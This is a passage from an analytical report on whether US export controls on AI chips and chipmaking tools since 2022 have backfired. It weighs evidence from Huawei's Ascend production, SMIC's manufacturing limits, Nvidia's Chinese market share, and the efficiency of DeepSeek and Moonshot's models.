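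The studies come closest to agreeing about suppliers. When American companies can no longer sell to a Chinese customer, Chinese companies that make similar products gain a market. These Chinese suppliers also avoid the losses of a company on the Entity List, unless Washington lists them too. Together, the studies suggest that a control can badly damage the company it names while helping Chinese firms that compete with that company's American suppliers.

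### The supercomputer that seemed to answer a ban

In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer. The next year another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place. It ran at 93 petaflops, or 93 million billion calculations a second, on processors designed and built in China, according to *Highlights* (2016) from TOP500, which ranks supercomputers. The timing alone does not show that the ban backfired.

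The history of the processor, the SW26010, makes that unlikely. insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) describes it as the fourth generation of a Chinese series that dates back to at least 2006. The third generation ran the Sunway BlueLight, a machine that began operating in 2011. TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93 Petaflop Machine* says the same research centre developed BlueLight and the newer machine. In the five years between them, the centre went from a 16-core chip to a 260-core chip that was about 20 times as fast. Designing such a chip and building a machine with 40,960 of them usually takes several years, so most of the work probably came before the ban.

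The ban may have brought the TaihuLight project more money or urgency, but it didn't start the project. TaihuLight is therefore a poor example of a provoked response, and a better one of China working towards self-reliance before the ban forced it to. The ban's effect is easier to see on Tianhe-2, which a different institution had built. By mid-2016 the plan was to upgrade that machine with a Chinese-made accelerator, a chip that takes over the heaviest calculations. The ban kept Intel's chips out of one machine, but that doesn't make it a success, because a Chinese alternative was already on its way.

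### From earlier controls to AI chips

When the US restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022, most Chinese AI companies were in roughly the same position as the importers in 2007. They lost an important American product but kept their customers, so the 2007 study gives some reason to expect them to do more research of their own. It also suggests that Chinese chipmakers would work harder on substitutes, because the AI companies now needed other suppliers. Huawei fits both patterns, since the Entity List cut it off from foreign suppliers and the chip controls removed its strongest competitors from the Chinese market.

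The earlier studies can't show how much harder China's chip companies would work. The 49% rise in R&D came from ordinary importers, many of which had done little or no research before. The chip companies already had support from a national fund, so some of their spending since 2022 would have happened anyway. That could make the rise smaller than in 2007, but it could also be larger because much more is at stake.

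They also provide little evidence about whether the effort would succeed. An importer in 2007 needed a replacement that was good enough for its own products. A company training frontier models needs chips close to the best in the world, which keep improving, and far more of them than the 40,960 in TaihuLight. A company that wants to supply a whole industry also has to care about the price of each chip and how many come out faulty, which matter much less to a government building one prestigious supercomputer. Without the best chipmaking machines, a Chinese company could design an excellent chip and find nobody able to produce it in bulk.

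The other difference is time. Liu and colleagues followed companies for six years after the 2007 rule and found more patents but slightly lower sales. They leave open whether the patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. Six years from October 2022 is late 2028, so if Chinese chipmakers needed that long to produce competitive chips, they would miss most of the period that Anthropic considers critical.

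## Chip and chipmaking controls since 2022 and China's own chip industry

Since October 2022, the US government has tried to stop China from buying the best AI chips and from making them. These aims can conflict, because a ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers the customers that Nvidia used to serve, while a ban on chipmaking tools limits how much they can produce. Whether the controls have backfired depends on which effect is larger, and that may change over time.

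### What China can't buy

As CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) explains, the October 2022 rules banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 Washington banned those as well. Chinese companies can still design advanced AI chips, but they can't order them from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's. That rule leaked badly. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and an AI chip contains one or more of them.)

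A Chinese chip as powerful as Nvidia's wouldn't fully replace it. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and switching to another platform is slow and expensive. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Huawei's alternative to CUDA crashed often. A model that ran on one generation of Huawei chips might also need major changes to run on the next.

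Manufacturing is harder than design. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and finer patterns let them fit more transistors on a chip. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which China can't import. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, uses older machines that print with a longer wavelength. SMIC can still produce fine patterns by printing a layer in several passes, but each pass takes time and adds another chance of error. It reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2021, three years after TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*.

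A chip factory also needs machines that lay down thin films, etch patterns into them and inspect the results. The US and its allies restrict the most advanced of these too, but China is closer to replacing them. Chinese firms supply about 40% of their home market for etching and film-deposition tools. But *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this and similar gains probably come from tools for older kinds of chip.

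In December 2024, the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls. HBM consists of stacks of memory placed right beside a processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires, so that the processor spends less time idle, waiting for data. The stacks are hard to make, and Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best, according to Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.

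### What was under way before 2022

China's 2014 chip fund and Made in China 2025 plan came well before the 2022 controls. Huawei had also designed an AI chip for phones in 2017 and one for servers, meant to rival Nvidia's, in 2018. TSMC manufactured both. Huawei turned to SMIC after Washington put it on the Entity List in 2019 and then extended those restrictions to foreign factories that used American technology.

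The national fund allows a rough test of whether the 2022 controls increased state spending. MERICS puts it at 139 billion yuan in the first phase (which ran until 2019), 204 billion in the second and 340 billion in the third (announced in 2024). The second phase was 47% bigger than the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan. The actual figure is about 14% higher.

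That is a modest break, and two earlier phases are too few to establish a trend. The second phase also came after Huawei's listing, so American pressure may have increased its size too. The fund is also only part of China's public support for the industry. CSIS estimates that support at about $150 billion since 2014, but gives no yearly breakdown that would show whether it jumped after 2022.

*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Beijing wants to buy the best American chips while building up its own industry. If so, selling China more chips wouldn't have made it give up on self-reliance. The history of China's chip fund supports this view.

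Policy on AI as a whole changed later. Chinese strategy documents used to call for international cooperation, but in April 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance across AI hardware and software. MERICS thinks the controls reinforced a belief in Beijing that dependence on the US was dangerous. That seems right, though the earlier US treatment of Huawei had already given Beijing good reason to believe it.

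### The customers Beijing couldn't win over

The industry had been held back by a lack of customers as well as money. For decades, the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, but they mostly kept buying better foreign ones. By 2025, domestic chips met about 30% of Chinese demand, far below the official target of 70%. CSIS argues that the controls succeeded where the government had failed, because they gave private buyers their own reason to switch to Chinese chips. Any company that relied on foreign chips now had to worry that Washington would cut it off.

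The best evidence comes from chipmaking tools. Chinese toolmakers had 10–15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Much of the growth seems to have been in tools for older chips, and factories could still legally import many foreign tools of that kind, so buyers didn't switch purely out of necessity. Fear of further controls is a plausible reason, but the Chinese government was also pushing companies to buy local tools, and those tools were improving. The market shares alone don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

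Chinese buyers of AI chips were slower to switch to domestic suppliers. In 2024, two years after the first rules, Nvidia sold more than a million of its weaker H20 chips in China, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips despite charging less. Nvidia's sales in China fell after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, and Beijing encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips even after the US agreed to let Nvidia sell a better chip there.

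ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that smugglers were still finding customers for Nvidia chips that year. Epoch AI expects that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. So their access to these chips has changed more than their demand for them.

A Chinese chipmaker benefits even from reluctant customers. Before the controls, it had to win them from Nvidia with an inferior product. Now it has more demand than it can meet, and each order brings in money and complaints that help it improve. This guaranteed market is the part of China's response that the controls most plausibly created, because the Chinese government already had the ambition and much of the money. Something similar happened on a small scale after the 2007 rule, when patents rose most among Chinese suppliers to the affected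 firms.

The controls may also have made Chinese companies more willing to work together. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has described leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims for over 70% self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But Beijing missed its last 70% target by a wide margin, and Huawei had reasons to build such a network from 2019, before the 2022 controls.

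### Production in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, its AI line, in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The chips differ in where their memory comes from:

- About 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can probably supply.
- About 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- About 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
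- About 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

Only about one chip in six therefore has Chinese HBM, and the estimate assumes that the foreign stockpile will run out this year. Huawei gets around the shortage by using slower memory in the 950PR, which can move data in and out of memory only half as fast as Huawei's previous chip. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for the stage at which an AI model processes a user's request, where slow memory matters less than when the model generates its answer.

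The shortage continued into the autumn. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer. If China's output is that small, even the figure of 240,000 chips may be too high.

Prices rose too. In September, Huawei quoted customers more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for the 950DT, the new model that does use HBM. That was 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026).

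Processors are no longer the main bottleneck. The research firm SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and expected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative and thought this capacity would let SMIC make millions of Ascend dies. The Decoder reported that Huawei is also building its own factories and has set up a toolmaking company, SiCarrier.

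However, SMIC is much less efficient than TSMC. It gets substantially fewer working dies from each wafer, and Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips. TSMC takes about three months with similar technology.

Poor yields also affect what Huawei can design. Flaws occur at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If there were an average of one fatal flaw in every 5 square centimetres (a rate invented for illustration), about 26% of dies the size of those in Huawei's 910C (6.65 square centimetres) would work, compared with 45% of dies the size of those in the newer 950 (4 square centimetres). Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve yields, though they have less room for circuits.

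SMIC can't easily make up for this by shrinking the circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process will probably fit only 20% more. Without better lithography machines, SMIC is unlikely to get past the equivalent of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation before the end of the decade.

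A Chinese EUV machine would remove that limit. CSIS mentions reports that former ASML engineers have built one in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. But a chip factory needs machines that run reliably day and night, and Chinese firms would have to build them in large numbers without second-hand parts. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

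### Why market share misleads

Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28% of the market. Alibaba's T-Head had 7%, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, had 5%.

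Other estimates of Nvidia's share are lower. ABC News cited a forecast by the brokerage firm Bernstein that Nvidia would have about 8% of the market in 2026 and Huawei about 50%. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the research firm TrendForce expected all foreign suppliers together to have 21%.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that its share in China had dropped to zero, which is hard to reconcile with 678,000 chips in six months. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%*, noted that IDC didn't say which products made up Nvidia's total. The estimates show Nvidia losing market share in China but differ on how much it has left.

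Chinese chipmakers can gain market share at home without China getting more chips. IDC's figures imply that Chinese customers received about two million AI chips in the first half of 2026. If Washington had blocked all of Nvidia's chips, China would have had a third fewer, and Huawei's share would have been about 43% instead of 28%, even though it made no more chips.

Market share based on chip counts also gives weak and powerful chips equal weight. CFR compared Nvidia's published plans with Huawei's and found that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. It then estimated each company's total output. The table uses CFR's most generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

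| Year | Huawei chips | Nvidia chips | Huawei's chip count as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

In this forecast, Huawei's chip output more than doubles relative to Nvidia's, but the total computing power of those chips falls by more than half relative to Nvidia's. In 2027, Huawei makes 40 chips for every 100 that Nvidia makes. If one Nvidia chip has the computing power of 17 Huawei chips, those 40 equal only two or three of Nvidia's.

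Newer estimates are similar. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of compute, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million. Huawei's compute would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the uncertainty range. The forecast gap between individual chips in 2027 is 17.5 times, also close to the earlier estimate.

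That agreement means less than it seems to, because both forecasts rely on the companies' published plans, which can change. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported in September that Huawei had brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters of a year. CFR had assumed that Huawei would still be making the 950 throughout 2027. Huawei plans for the 960 to be twice as powerful as the 950, so if it arrives early and in large numbers, the gap could be closer to nine times than 17. That would still be wider than in 2025, and Huawei admitted when it announced the new date that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand.

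Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips in each system. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's main system, and Epoch AI considers this arguably Huawei's most competitive area. But large systems use up scarce chips quickly. Even on the generous assumptions in the table, CFR calculates that Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027.

Huawei's chips may also offer less processing power for the money. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much processing power per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, assuming prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. At Huawei's September price of about $37,000, the B300 would offer more than six times as much. The comparison is rough, because Huawei's price covers a complete card and a Chinese buyer might have to pay a smuggler far more than $40,000 for a B300.

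Even with a small fraction of Nvidia's output, China could concentrate its chips and give one favoured lab enough to train a very large model. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), although some of its chips may contain dies that TSMC made. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* set out to check.

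For now, most Chinese developers of frontier models prefer not to depend on domestic chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese suppliers held more than half the market, but Nvidia remained dominant in the most demanding work.

### The lost market and the production ceiling

Critics of the controls point to the customers Nvidia has lost. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and he has complained that US policy forced the company to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

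The immediate loss may be smaller than it appears from these figures. In late 2025, as CFR noted, Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand, so it could sell other buyers many of the chips it might have sent to China. Losing Chinese developers could harm Nvidia for longer. Tech Policy Press points out that they used to build their software around CUDA. Once a company has paid to rewrite its programs for Huawei's chips, it has less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington lifts every restriction.

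Defenders of the controls answer that China's spending hasn't overcome the limits on production. After 12 years and about $150 billion in public funding, SMIC still uses refinements of the process generation it reached in 2021. Huawei's newest chip, the 950, has less total processing power than its predecessor, the 910C, and on one common measure has about half the power of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

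They can also ask what Huawei would be like today without any controls. By 2018 it had designed a rival to Nvidia's chips and had TSMC to manufacture it. When it found a way around the rules in 2023 and 2024, it went back to TSMC for millions of dies. Without the controls, Huawei would have had to compete with Nvidia for Chinese customers, but it could have done so with much better chips, because it would still have had TSMC, its best manufacturer.

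Some critics of the chip bans would keep the restrictions on chipmaking tools. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) says that sweeping chip bans are speeding up China's rise, but it supports the allied restrictions on EUV machines and other advanced tools as a much better way to slow China down. Selling China more chips while withholding the tools would make it harder for Huawei to find customers, but it would also immediately give Chinese AI labs more compute.

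The value of that trade depends on how long the production ceiling lasts. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia a total advantage of about 100 times, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute if it had only Chinese HBM. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as China supplied, Huawei would reach only about 11%.

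Huawei's main hope after that is to stack layers of processor circuits, which it plans to do in Ascend chips from 2030. Nvidia expects to stack processors two years earlier, with a better manufacturing process. Forecasts this far ahead could easily be wrong, and Chinese engineers have already got further without EUV machines than the controls were meant to allow. But if the forecast is roughly right, Huawei will have more customers than it can supply for the rest of the decade. Critics' feared stronger competitor would then emerge in the 2030s, when Nvidia might have to win back a generation of Chinese developers who had learned to work without it.

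## DeepSeek and the claim that scarcity produced efficiency

Chinese AI companies will have far less computing power than their American rivals for years, but they can try to do more with each chip. DeepSeek, a lab that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, seemed to show how much this could achieve. In December 2024 it released V3, a model that matched leading American ones on many standard tests, and reported that the chips for the final training run would have cost only $5.6 million to rent. R1, which reasons at length before answering, followed in January 2025. Some commentators concluded that Chinese engineers had learned to be efficient because of American export controls.

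### What DeepSeek did with its chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800, a slowed-down H100, was one of the weaker chips Nvidia designed for China after the October 2022 rules. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain that H800s in the same server exchange data at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for H100s.

The biggest saving comes from running only part of the model at a time. V3 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token goes to eight of them, plus one that always runs. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it takes about 250 billion calculations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes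 2,448 billion.

DeepSeek also cut the memory V3 needs to generate text. A language model produces each new token using intermediate results from all the earlier ones, which it stores so that it doesn't have to compute them again. V3 compresses these results to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with Llama's 516. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

Labs usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory and can in theory be processed twice as fast. With so few bits, very large and very small values get lost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains how the engineers avoided this by rescaling numbers in small groups and regularly moving running totals into a more precise format. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

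The last big saving came from cutting the time chips spent waiting for data. V3's experts are spread across many chips, which constantly send tokens to one another, and sending them between servers took about as long as the calculations. Doing the two in turn would have left the chips idle about half the time, so DeepSeek designed a schedule, DualPipe, that moves one batch of data while the chips work on another.

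Only some of these techniques have much to do with the H800's slower links.

| Technique | What it mainly saves | Connection to the slower links |
|---|---|---|
| Running a few experts per token | Calculation | None; it adds traffic between chips |
| Compressing attention memory | Memory | None |
| Training in 8-bit numbers | Calculation and memory | Indirect; smaller numbers also mean less data to send |
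| Overlapping calculation and communication | Waiting time | Partial; it also helps when traffic is light |
| Not splitting single calculations across chips | Traffic within a server | Direct |
| Sending each token to at most four servers | Traffic between servers | Weak |

DeepSeek's clearest response to the H800 was to avoid tensor parallelism. Labs often use this method to split a single calculation across the chips in one server, but the chips then have to exchange partial results constantly, which H800s did too slowly for training. The four-server limit, which Zhao and colleagues also mention as a response to the H800, would have been at least as useful on H100s, because it reduces traffic between servers, which the American rules hadn't slowed.

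Any lab would want the other techniques. DeepSeek had already used experts and compressed attention memory in its previous model, V2. Google researchers had published GShard, a large expert-based design, by 2021, before the chip controls.

There is better evidence that the controls limited how many chips DeepSeek had. Its network design could have connected up to 16,384, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the company to just over 2,000. A lab with fewer chips has more reason to use them efficiently, but a lab with all 16,384 would have wanted the same efficiency gains so that it could train a bigger model.

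### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek got its figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours, each an hour of work by one chip, by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Those hours equal about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, took nearly all of them (2.664 million).

DeepSeek said that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. Because it is the rent for a single run, it also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. It probably also excludes the cost of training the R1-series model that DeepSeek used to teach V3 to reason. R1's final stage, in which the model practised on problems and received rewards for good answers, took only about $294,000 of computing, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

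The basic claim is plausible. University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* calculated that the company's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but couldn't confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips. The company may have had far more in total. Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't verify, that it had 50,000 chips from the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If so, V3's cluster was about 4% of the total. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that American security agencies have since alleged that DeepSeek understated V3's cost in another way, by training on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

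### The backfire argument and the replies

Brookings argued that "scarcity fosters innovation." American labs, by contrast, can solve many problems by adding more chips, so they have little reason to economise. Eichengreen (2025), in *Will US Export Restrictions Work?*, also counted DeepSeek as evidence against the controls, which he compared with American limits on technology exports to France in the 1960s.

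However, V3 didn't test the controls at full strength. Washington allowed H800 sales to China until October 2023, and Amodei thinks DeepSeek probably got its H800s before then, so V3 is poor evidence that tight controls fail. It is also a weaker example of scarcity, because the H800 was close to the H100 in most ways that matter for AI.

Costs were also falling long before V3. Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability drops about fourfold a year. His company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly a year before V3, and he thought V3 was weaker by enough to halve the cost again. He would therefore have expected V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. He says only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $40 million, the expected cost of V3 would be about $5 million, slightly less than DeepSeek's figure. That is why he calls DeepSeek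 "on-trend at best".

This calculation depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020, a team that Amodei worked with estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, V3 should have cost about $12 million, so DeepSeek would have trained it for half the expected price. The result also depends on which American model V3 is compared with. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, about 30 times V3's figure. But Meta chose a design that needs almost ten times as much computation per token, and the two figures may not count costs in the same way.

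The controls could have mattered even if V3 was on trend. A lab without enough chips for experiments would normally fall behind, and extra effort may have kept DeepSeek level. Amodei argued that DeepSeek wasn't especially short of chips. He cited unconfirmed reports that it had 50,000, which he estimated was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had, and concluded that the controls "were not the main factor" in its innovations. But a few months later, DeepSeek's own engineers wrote that regulation had limited their cluster.

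DeepSeek may also have been trying to use computing power efficiently before it had to. Gregory Allen of CSIS testified to Congress that its methods showed the influence of High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, which had already worked intensively on getting more out of its computers. Engineers with that background might well have built something like V3 even if there had been no export controls.

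DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips, and that it had never been money. He evidently thought DeepSeek would do better with more chips, which counts against the idea that the controls helped the company overall. But a shortage can hurt a company and still make its engineers more inventive. His remark is therefore better evidence about whether China gained from the controls than about whether they caused any of V3's efficiency.

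Even if export controls caused all of DeepSeek's efficiency gains, those gains would help China catch up with the United States only if American labs couldn't use the same methods, which DeepSeek published. If a technique doubles what every chip can do, a country with ten times as many chips still has ten times as much effective compute. Allen sees some merit in the view that the controls failed to restrain China's AI industry, but he rejects the idea that DeepSeek made large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. Amodei expected labs in both countries to spend their savings on smarter models instead of buying fewer chips. Investors briefly feared that demand for chips would fall, and Nvidia's shares dropped by 17%, but Taboga notes that demand for AI chips didn't decline over the next eighteen months.

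Techniques that only make up for slow links between chips are an exception. They do little for labs with fast links, so they let Chinese companies recover part of what they lost to export controls. These techniques accounted for a small part of the savings in V3.

### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released its next major model, V4, in April 2026. It handles long texts much more efficiently than V3.2, an earlier model. At a million tokens, the largest version of V4 needs 27% as much calculation per token and 10% as much attention memory, according to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found more efficient forms of attention because they had less compute, whereas American labs had at first used more compute on an inefficient technique.

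However, training V4 took about three times as much computation as training V3, by a common rule of thumb that multiplies active parameters by training tokens. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, while V4's largest version has 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion. As Amodei had expected, DeepSeek put its savings into a bigger model.

DeepSeek also dropped V3's limit on how many servers each token could reach, and found a better way to hide communication time. Its engineers calculate that V4 needs one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion calculations a second, and that faster links bring little benefit. They tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. If they are right, an export control that only slows the links between chips would achieve less now than it did in 2022.

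Since DeepSeek hasn't named V4's training chips, outsiders can't repeat the cost calculation they made for V3. Some evidence suggests that the chip shortage slowed DeepSeek down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities, and had gone back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems delayed the release. V4 came out 16 months after V3. If the report is accurate, any estimate of how scarcity affected DeepSeek should include the delay, although Beijing's preference for Huawei was partly to blame.

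Huawei chips have since taken on a larger role. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained V4's largest version on 1,000 Huawei chips. Post-training refines a model after pre-training. It took less than 0.2% of V3's GPU-hours, although labs now spend much more on it. The team's claim doesn't show which chips DeepSeek itself used for that stage. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, wrote that Chinese chips run models successfully but still struggle with the far more complex work of training them.

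V5 may be a harder test. Li (2026) says in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek plans to train it mainly on Huawei chips. Liang has told investors that using more domestic chips for training is a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains that the companies need each other because Huawei has no leading AI lab to show what its chips can do and DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". In September 2026 DeepSeek adapted several of its main programming tools to Huawei's chips. By early December it had also released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The controls' influence is easier to see here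 than in V3's design, because a lab that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have much less reason to write software for Huawei, unless Beijing insisted.

### Kimi K3 and the price of efficiency

In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. K3 sends each token to only 16 of its 896 experts, but it still uses 104 billion parameters per token, nearly three times as many as V3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that better designs and training methods made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. That gain falls between Amodei's two estimates of normal yearly progress, so it doesn't suggest that Chinese labs were improving unusually fast.

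K3's price wasn't remarkable either. Moonshot charged half as much for K3's output as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas DeepSeek had charged about a twenty-seventh as much for R1's output as OpenAI charged for the comparable o1-preview. K3 also tends to give long answers, which uses up part of the saving. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running each model through the same tests.

| Model | Developer's country | Cost of the tests | Tokens per second |
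|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | $640 | 52 |

K3 was 29% cheaper to test than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the slowest of the six. Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker American model, was the cheapest. Businesses can still save a lot with Chinese models if they don't need the best. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how firms use AI, told Osmonbekov that GLM-5.2 and two earlier Kimi models handle about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. At the frontier, however, most of the price advantage R1 had in early 2025 was gone.

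Prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency because companies set their own profit margins, and a chip shortage can raise the price of a model that is cheap to run. After K3's release, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough capacity. K3's price therefore doesn't prove that Moonshot's engineers had lost their advantage in efficiency, but the pause does show that the company still needed more chips despite efficient design.

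Moonshot also seems to have kept seeking the best American chips. A White House official said it had built K3 with banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The official also accused Moonshot of copying from American models. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted more of Nvidia's advanced chips for a much larger successor to K3.

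In November, documents emerged that appeared to show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China. The company disputes them, according to Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, an eighth of the number in V3's cluster, although each B300 is much more powerful than an H800. If Moonshot did train K3 on banned chips, the model is better evidence of gaps in enforcement than of what engineers can do without good hardware.

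### Open release as a second response

DeepSeek and Moonshot let anyone download V3, R1, V4 and K3. This suits developers that are short of chips, because customers can run the models on their own hardware. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, suggest that downloadable models also protect users. A Chinese firm that depends on an American company's model could lose access overnight, but nobody can easily take back a model the firm has downloaded.

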